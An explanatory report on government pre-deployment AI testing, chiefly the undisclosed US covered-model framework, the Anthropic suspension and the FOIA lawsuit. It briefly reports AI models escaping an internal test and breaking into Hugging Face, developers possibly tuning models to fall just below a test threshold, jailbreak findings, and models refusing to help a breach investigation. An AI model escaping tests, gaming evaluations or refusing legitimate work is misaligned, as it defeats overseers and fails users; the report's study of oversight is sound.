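# Transparency of Non-Public AI Review Frameworks: Can Undisclosed Voluntary Testing Provide Meaningful Oversight?

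## What a government review of an AI model involves, and what can be kept secret about it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it. Developers do most of it themselves, but since late 2023 governments have also tested some of the most capable general-purpose models. Government testers look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They also try to get around the safeguards that developers build to block those abilities. In the United States and the United Kingdom, companies submit their models voluntarily, and each government withholds much of the rules, tests or results. The clearest example is the US "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" of 31 July 2026, which the public cannot read. Under this framework, federal agencies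 review models with advanced cyber capabilities.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies in the seats, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, as the Associated Press explained in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A buyer can look up both the standard and the car's score. By contrast, a government that reviews an AI model may withhold the standard, the results or both. How much outside oversight is possible depends on what is withheld and from whom.

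### Who does the testing

In the United States, the unclassified work is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated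 memoranda of understanding, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such memoranda state what each side intends to do and usually create no duty that a court would enforce.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, is responsible for the classified work. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model's cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model".

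The UK's tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's AI minister said the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023 (Narayan, 2025). Its budget is about eight times that of CAISI, the other civilian body, which receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures.

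### From access to decision

A review starts when the developer gives the testers access to a model. Ordinary customer access is not enough, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it, and a user might find wording that gets past the refusal. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, without its usual training to refuse, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. It also asks for regular talks with the developer's own testers and access to their results. In the United States, developers also frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

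The testers then run several kinds of test. In the cheapest, which are automated, the model answers sets of questions and a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model uses software tools to complete tasks with many steps. Often the task is to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Red-teamers, specialists who play the attacker, probe the model by hand. The slowest method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare what people achieve with the model's help with what they achieve using existing tools such as internet search.

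UK AISI planned to arrange these methods in tiers and move up a tier when the results looked worrying. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. A standard round with some manual work also takes one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming takes several weeks. The US order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "trusted partners", organisations cleared to use it before general release. On the British timings, a model that raised concern at every tier could take up all 30 days. To save time, UK AISI writes and reviews its methods and a draft of its report before the model arrives.

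Scores mean little on their own, so testers compare them with a baseline, which is how well people or earlier models do on the same tasks, and with a threshold if one exists. A threshold is the test result or capability level at which a rule applies to the model or a safeguard becomes necessary. These comparisons are uncertain because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or only that the testers failed to draw it out. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it is far from getting everything out of a model that a well-motivated attacker could.

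The last step is deciding whether to release the model, delay it or restrict access to chosen users. The developer normally makes this decision in both countries. In its early policy, which it published as the AI Safety Institute (2024), UK AISI said that it was not responsible for release decisions and did not aim to designate any system as "safe". In the United States, a finding that a model has crossed the NSA's threshold can lead to early government access and a joint choice of trusted partners, but it does not block the release.

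### What "voluntary" means in law

Neither country has a national statute that requires developers to submit models for these tests, and neither testing body can stop a release on its own authority. Under section 3(c) of the US order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, though Congress could still create one by statute. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so neither a developer who dislikes its treatment nor a citizen who believes an agency skipped a review can sue under the order.

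The UK government was asked in Parliament what it could do to delay or prohibit a model that UK AISI judged a serious weapons risk. In reply, AI minister Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) cited sectoral laws, such as the procurement statute that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, but named no power to block a release. He has since declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But when he promised stronger protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

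In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order's review windows and partner tiers could become de facto requirements, and security executives in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* expect customers to start asking whether a model went through the review. The government can also intervene directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

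The testers' position is no more secure than the developers'. According to reports in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan later confirmed UK AISI was testing the latest generation, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

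### Seven things to publish or withhold

"Secret testing" can mean several quite different arrangements. A government can disclose or withhold each of these separately:

| Item | What it covers | What an outsider cannot tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | The steps, the deadlines, who handles the model and the report | Whether the agency skipped a step |
| Legal authority | The statute, order or agreement behind the review, and its limits | What the agency may demand, and who can challenge it |
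| Participants | Which developers take part, with which models, and which partners get early access | Which models escaped review |
| Criteria and thresholds | What brings a model into the review, and which result has consequences | Whether the agency treats similar models alike |
| Test methods | The tasks, the scoring, the effort to draw out abilities | Whether a score means what the testers take it to mean |
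| Results | Scores, weaknesses, remaining uncertainty | What the model can do and how well its safeguards held |
| Decisions and reasons | What the agency and the developer did about the results, and why | Whether a bad result changed anything |

Governments can keep some parts of a review secret and publish others. The American order is public law, but the threshold it calls for is classified. UK AISI's policy is to publish some of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential. The list of participants can also be sensitive. When a parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their newest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, refused to give a "running commentary", for commercial and security reasons. By July he had told Parliament that the institute had early access to recent core models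 from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that at least some of the earlier secrecy was a choice.

A document can also be secret from some readers and open to others. The public is the largest audience and has the least power to compel anything. Legislators can summon officials, control budgets and sometimes read classified material. Courts can decide whether the law permits an agency to withhold a record. Cleared auditors, who are allowed to see secret material but have no part in producing it, can check tests that cannot be published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving federally funded research centres that job under the US order. Other testers, in allied governments or independent laboratories, can repeat a test if they know enough about it.

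Reviewers sometimes also limit what the developer can learn about a review. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its test sessions, and it is still working out how much it can tell them without revealing its full methodology.

### Why governments keep parts of a review secret

Officials and companies usually give one of four reasons for keeping parts of a review secret. The most intuitive is that publication could reveal hazardous details, because a test for dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. If a question set on making a nerve agent were published with its marking scheme, readers could learn which steps matter and what a right answer looks like.

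Gaming a test means doing well on it by fitting to its details without having the quality it is meant to measure. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions stay secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Scale AI, a company that built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, keeps its data secret for this reason. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to tests in wide circulation. However, Taylor (2026), the official who established CAISI, calls for public and interpretable safety benchmarks in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

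Testing puts trade secrets at risk because the testers handle products that competitors have not seen. A rival who learned that a company had just submitted a model could guess that a launch was near, so UK AISI uses a code name for each main company and another for each testing exercise.

One argument for secrecy is that companies speak more freely in private. An engineer who knows a way around her company's safeguards may tell a government tester in confidence, but keep quiet if the warning could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The argument is strongest when participation is voluntary, because a company that regrets its openness can stop taking part.

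These reasons for secrecy apply to some of the seven items better than others. Concerns about hazardous detail and gaming apply mostly to test methods, and sometimes to exact thresholds. Trade secrecy is relevant to participants and results, while the need for candour is relevant to results and to the exchanges behind a decision. All four are harder to apply to the basic procedure, or to the legal authority, which the US government did publish.

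### Four questions for meaningful oversight

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. AI testing involves two such relationships, because the developer answers, up to a point, to the agency, and the agency answers to the public. A confidential review can hold the developer accountable to the agency while giving the public no way to judge the agency. The review may make models safer if developers fix the weaknesses that testers find, but outsiders have to take that benefit on trust.

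Oversight is meaningful, on this view, to the extent that someone outside the arrangement, neither the developer nor the reviewing agency, can answer yes to four questions:

1. Can they learn the rule?
2. Can they check that the agency and the developer followed it?
3. Can they judge whether the test was sound?
4. Can they make a failure have consequences?

What people know about a review can depend on who they are. A cleared auditor may know details that a newspaper reader does not. Their knowledge can also be partial. For example, someone may know that a review lasts up to 30 days but not which models it covers.

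A statement that testing took place is not enough to check compliance. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which are available earlier than the model to be released and resemble it. This may be a sensible way to handle short deadlines, but a reader told only that a model was "tested before release" cannot tell how closely the proxy resembled it.

Whether a test is sound is even harder to judge, because the field has few settled methods for an outsider to compare it with. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Final scores can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an AI agent can appear to have booked a flight correctly but have made a huge mistake along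 the way, which shows up only in the full record of its steps. An auditor would need those logs, not just the score, to catch the mistake.

Whether a review has consequences depends on power over the developer as much as on information. After a report is published, the public can complain, customers can go elsewhere and legislators can ask questions, but under a voluntary arrangement none of them can make the developer submit its next model. The private evaluation firms that AI companies have begun to promote have the same weakness, because the companies can limit the firms' access or drop their evaluations.

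## The White House framework for covered frontier models

Unlike a private evaluation firm, the US government has legal powers over the companies whose models it asks to test. It used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed the order behind the review. Officials finished the framework seven weeks later, described it to a small group of companies and decided not to publish it. Outsiders have had to piece together its contents from the order, a records lawsuit and unnamed people who know what officials told the companies.

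### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and a framework around it. They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

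Section 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under section 3(b), the agencies were to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model early. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the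 order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models for defence.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. It doesn't limit how long those partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the 30 days simply as a period before release.

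The order uses the word "classified" only in section 3(a) and does not apply it to the framework in section 3(b), the list of trusted partners or the names of participating companies. Officials could still classify any of these later, but the order does not direct them to. It also does not direct them to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* pointed out.

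According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Companies therefore had some influence over the terms before anyone asked them to take part.

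### The directive to Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The two fullest public accounts of what happened in June come from critics of the administration. One is the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which five Democratic senators sent to the White House and three departments on 3 August. The other is the complaint that Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit, filed on 1 September in its lawsuit to obtain the framework's text.

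According to the senators, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

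The accounts differ on how fast this happened. Protect Democracy, the plaintiff, alleges in its complaint that Commerce gave the company ninety minutes to comply and that the worldwide suspension came within ninety minutes. The senators write "within hours", which does not rule out the ninety-minute deadline. The complaint also states that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model, while the senators call the authority "infrequently used".

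Commerce and Anthropic then negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.

OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on the same day that Mythos 5 returned for selected users. According to the U.S. Senate letter, OpenAI did this "following discussions with the Administration". Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The allegation is made "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model became generally available on 9 July, after the government had worked closely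 with the company. The restriction lasted about two weeks. The timing is consistent with a government request, but neither the letter nor the complaint establishes whether officials asked for the limits or OpenAI offered them.

Google said on 21 July that it, too, had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. By then, three leading American developers had dealt with the government over access to their newest models without a finished framework to work from.

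### A finished framework that few people have read

According to CBS News, a White House official confirmed at the start of August that the administration had completed the framework, but gave no details of its contents. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes an unnamed official as telling an Axios reporter on 3 August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

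On 4 August, officials briefed a group of companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the day of the meeting (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). If they are right, the companies were less involved in drafting the framework than the order's phrase "with AI developers" suggests.

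Three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the text, and the White House declined to comment. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, also citing unnamed people, reported that officials told the companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August.

The administration's reasons for secrecy are known mostly secondhand. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports two defences, national security and the "evolving nature" of the document. Other accounts give the second some support. Two of Mitchell's sources said that some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance, and Forlini found it unclear on the day of the briefing whether the text was final. But an agency can publish a document that it expects to revise, with a date on each version.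 In the "broadcast" remark, the official named no harm that publication would cause and asserted only that the choice belongs to the administration.

### What the framework reportedly contains

The government has confirmed a few facts about the document. When it refused to give the text to Protect Democracy in late October, it had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of that list by the small outlet Bot Mutiny, describes a seven-page Word file named "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. Everything else about the contents comes from the order or from anonymous sources.

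| Question | Answer | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks | Unnamed sources, in Nolan |
| What about open-weight models? | Exempt for now, though officials may add them | Unnamed sources, in Mitchell |
| When does a developer submit a model? | As close to launch as possible, not at an early stage of training | Unnamed sources, in Nolan |
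| How long does the government have it? | Up to 30 days | The published order |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from various parts of the administration, not a single agency | Unnamed sources, in Nolan |
| Where does the model stay? | In high-security environments that log access in detail, with limits on employees' use | An Axios report, relayed by Nolan |

A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer who knows only these phrases cannot tell whether the framework covers its next model.

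The preference for nearly finished models makes technical sense because developers keep training a model and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch. Tests of an early version may therefore be a poor guide to the product customers get. But testing this late leaves little time to correct problems. If reviewers find a serious weakness, the developer must either fix it under commercial pressure or postpone the launch.

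Limits on employees' access would address the risk that a model causes harm before its release, which release rules usually miss. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of the models involved had not been released. A review that restricts only customers' access doesn't address that risk. If the reported term is accurate, the framework partly does, at least during the review. But the risk may begin much earlier, since a company can use a model internally for months before it has a version that is nearly ready to launch.

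The largest reported exemption is for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Nolan notes that this exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review could hardly have compelled Chinese companies to take part. The exemption matters more for American developers such as Nvidia. Some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could choose to submit a model.

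A seven-page document has little room for detailed test methods. Most of the technical material that could help an attacker is probably in the NSA's classified benchmark, although a short document can still contain a sensitive threshold or security procedure.

### Trusted partners

The choice of trusted partners may have more practical effect on companies outside the leading developers than the tests do. A bank or software supplier with early access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities can find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, while its competitors have to wait for access.

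The government's list of withheld records is the best official evidence of how it approves partners for early access. The list includes 28 messages, 46 pages in all, in which the government told AI developers which partners they could give access to "a covered model" before release. Most are emails, and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny, the government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve some or all of them.

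The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date and one day before Mythos 5 returned to selected users and GPT-5.6 became available to a limited audience. The latest is dated 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so, and they continued after the briefing. The list does not name the models, so the link between the first message and the events of 26 June is an inference from the dates.

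If the partners do come from customer lists, an organisation that buys nothing from a leading developer may be excluded. Protect Democracy raises this worry about independent and open-source software developers, whose code runs inside many other products and who "seemingly have no means" of becoming partners. The government also has not said whether foreign governments can qualify. Axios asked the European Union and the United Kingdom, and neither gave an answer.

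There is a reasonable case for keeping partners' names private. A published list would tell criminals and foreign intelligence services which organisations hold an unreleased model that can attack computer systems, and it would reveal a developer's customers to its rivals. Neither concern applies to publishing the selection criteria. The government could state, for example, that partners must operate critical infrastructure and meet a given security standard.

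### How voluntary is the arrangement?

The bar on mandatory licensing in section 3(c) applies only to section 3. Under section 5(a)(i) of the Federal Register text, the order does not impair the authority that other laws give agencies. Export controls rest on such laws, so the administration can keep the review voluntary, as the order requires, and still use export controls to suspend a model.

The Anthropic directive showed how strong that route can be. On paper it applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so the export restriction became a worldwide shutdown that cut off Americans too. Any developer that sells to the general public without verifying customers' nationality would face the same problem.

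A developer deciding whether to decline a review has to consider what happened in June. Every company in the industry saw it, so unnamed officials need not threaten anything. A legal briefing on Mondaq concludes that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

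The evidence for outright coercion is weaker than these descriptions imply. The directive came before the framework existed, and the reported trigger was a way around Anthropic's safeguards, not a refusal to cooperate. No public account describes a company that declined a review and suffered for it. Staged releases also predate the order. According to CBS News, Anthropic announced in April that it would give Mythos to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences. OpenAI may have had similar reasons for its own limited release in June.

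The administration also has a fair argument that emergency powers and voluntary testing serve different purposes. A government that learns of a serious flaw in a model already on sale may need to act within hours, and a framework built on consent cannot do that. Even the senators concede that officials may have been responding to real security concerns. They object that without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell an emergency measure from a bargaining tool. They ask which legal authority the administration relies on when it tells a developer, formally or informally, to modify a model, and whether officials have raised the prospect of export controls in doing so. They also ask how a company can rebut or appeal a finding.

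On the public evidence, companies enter the review voluntarily, but they cannot count on being free to sell a powerful model without the government's consent, because Commerce has already shown that it can withdraw that freedom at short notice. How much pressure the framework puts on developers depends largely on whether a company that takes part and passes is protected from a later directive. The reported contents include no such promise. If one exists, refusing the review has much more serious consequences than the order suggests.

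### The coalition's case for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president to ask for the public release of the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has unusually broad support. Its lead signatories are Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation. Other signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The signatories accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they want it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

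The government is getting access to powerful technology before anyone else, and critics of the framework's secrecy mainly argue that the public cannot hold it accountable without seeing the terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already compared the review to bank regulation in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement it issued in August. It said that outside auditors need to know how the regulator defines a violation, and savers need to know that their bank must meet strong standards. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that secrecy casts doubt on both favourable and unfavourable decisions. Critics can suspect that a model passed because its developer has friends in the administration, or that officials restricted one, as they did in June, because of a grudge.

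The best published defence of the secrecy is a Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities that matter for cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. The columnist rejects the comparison with safety regulation, arguing that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe and that the public should not expect the review to do so.

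This is a good reason to withhold findings. If the NSA learns that a new model can break a widely used kind of software, announcing it before anyone has repaired the software would help attackers. The argument is weaker for withholding a definition of "state-of-the-art" or a list of the agencies involved. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, likewise told Mitchell that he could see reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". If the review is mainly a way for the government to prepare, as the columnist argues, officials cannot also offer it to the public as an assurance that someone has checked the models.

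The coalition overstates its case in places. The letter treats the power to deny or restrict public access as part of the framework, but section 3(c) rules out a licensing requirement, and the government used export law in the one known shutdown. Publishing the seven pages might therefore reveal little about when the government will shut down a model. The organisers' press release also calls the framework the only federal check on models before deployment, although CAISI tests unreleased models under its own agreements. CAISI's work has also become harder to see. In his *CAISI Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

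#### Do large companies gain an advantage?

The signatories warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could shape the market in their favour and entrench their models. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) likewise complained that only the big companies have read the rules.

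Knowing the rules is one possible advantage, and reputation is another. Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and open-weight developers cannot be sure of getting a review. Some of them told Nolan that their exemption could hurt them for this reason. Using customer lists to find trusted partners may add to the effect, since buying from a leading developer could become the way to get its next model early.

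However, the burdens of the review fall on the leading developers. They may have to delay a launch by a month or more, move the model into secure facilities and keep some of their own staff away from it. A smaller company whose model falls below the threshold can release it without waiting. Semafor cited people who told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' top products and leave out cheaper software. Nolan also notes that companies trying to catch up could benefit from having fewer obstacles. Nvidia, a large company with an interest in open models, attended the briefing, so the administration did not shut out every company with that interest.

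Which effect is larger depends on how much buyers value the review. The argument that it favors incumbents is plausible but unproven. Security executives expect customers to ask about the review, but no one has yet shown that a smaller developer lost a sale because its model had not gone through it. Publishing the framework would give every developer the same knowledge of the rules, but customers who prefer reviewed models would still prefer them. Open-weight developers would also need a way to take part, or at least a public statement that being exempt does not reflect badly on them.

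#### Can other developers prepare?

Some critics argue that uninvited developers cannot prepare, though the coalition letter does not say so explicitly. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that missed the briefing may stay out of the review because they know too little about it. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one has a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

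Section 3(b)(i) of the order partly addresses this problem by letting a developer ask the government, even during development, whether its model qualifies. Very few companies are close to the frontier, so officials could deal with each one directly. There is also a sound reason not to tell every developer the threshold, since a company that knew the exact score could tune its model to land just below it on the test while leaving the dangerous ability largely intact.

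Most preparation does not depend on the threshold. If the reported terms are accurate, a developer needs a secure place to keep the model, a system that logs every use and a way to limit its own employees' access. These take time and money. A company that attended the briefing in August could start then, while one that was not invited might learn of the requirements only when it asked about a specific model, perhaps weeks before launch. The government could publish the security requirements without revealing anything about its tests.

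The five senators were more worried about customers than about developers. They argue in the U.S. Senate letter that buyers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence is mixed. They report that the stock price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the Anthropic directive, but a share price can rise for many reasons. They also point out that the company whose network OpenAI's models had breached had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused to help. Those refusals came from the models' own safeguards, and the senators suggest that developers are overcautious because the government's process is opaque, but they offer no evidence for this.

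### Requests to Congress and the administration, and what is still unknown

The senators asked for an unclassified reply to nine questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have let the administration protect its benchmark while explaining who decides, under which law and with what right of appeal. About a week after the deadline, the coalition was still asking for policymakers to have full access to the framework. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a statutory alternative, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She told Nolan that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

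Others tried to get the document through freedom-of-information requests. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed one in August and told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Protect Democracy took its own request to court, and on 30 October the government refused there to release any of the text.

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and it seems to have remained so in early December. On 3 December the White House announced new dates for audits and board committees, but these were for a separate accord that six companies had signed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No full copy of the framework appears to have leaked.

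The largest gaps concern what happens after a test. The government's reference to partners for "a covered model" implies that officials have treated at least one model as covered, but they have not said which one or how many others there are. It is unclear from the early August statements, which were about the framework, whether the NSA had finished its benchmark. It is also unclear what officials do when a model performs alarmingly well on the benchmark. They might ask for stronger safeguards, a longer period with trusted partners or a delay, but whether any developer has refused such a request is not known.

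## The lawsuit for the framework's text

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. An agency may withhold a record only if one of nine exemptions applies. In court, the agency must justify its refusal and the judge reads the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in a records case against the Justice Department. Protect Democracy requested the covered-model framework under FOIA. After almost three months and a lawsuit, it had received the document's title, date and length.

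### From the requests to the refusal

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent the same request to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. The other three cover the terms, companies and legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that agencies and AI companies use to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House announced GOLD EAGLE in July under the same executive order as the framework.

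Protect Democracy also asked for expedited processing, which FOIA grants when there is an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. On 17 August ONCD answered that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to its lawyer (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*). It sued on 1 September, a few days before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days but well after the ten-day deadline for agencies to rule on expedition. The draft order that Protect Democracy (2026) gave the court would have required the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over the records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and names the exemption the agency relies on.

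OSTP quickly released its first documents, and by 15 September it had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, the AI critic Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The readable text revealed little more than that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On the same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy still wanted the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes and the terms that GOLD EAGLE offers to AI companies. It stopped asking for the lists of participating companies and instead requested documents identifying the trusted partners.

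ONCD replied on 30 October that the four agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. El-Mallawany had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule. A schedule usually sets dates but still lets an agency claim exemptions, so the refusal may not have broken the agreement.

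| Withheld record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners they could give early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

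### Was the framework properly classified?

Exemption 1 covers records properly classified under an executive order. The relevant order, Executive Order 13526, requires an official with classification authority to find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and to be able to describe the damage. The information must also concern a subject the order lists, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. Rules for handling AI models that can break into computers could plausibly qualify.

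The timing is a bigger problem for the government. In the "broadcast" remark of 3 August, the unnamed official implied that the framework was unclassified. This is consistent with Executive Order 14409, which calls for classifying only the benchmark, and with the briefing for companies the next day. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see classified material. Some AI company employees have clearances, so the briefing doesn't prove that the text was unclassified, but a judge could reasonably ask who attended.

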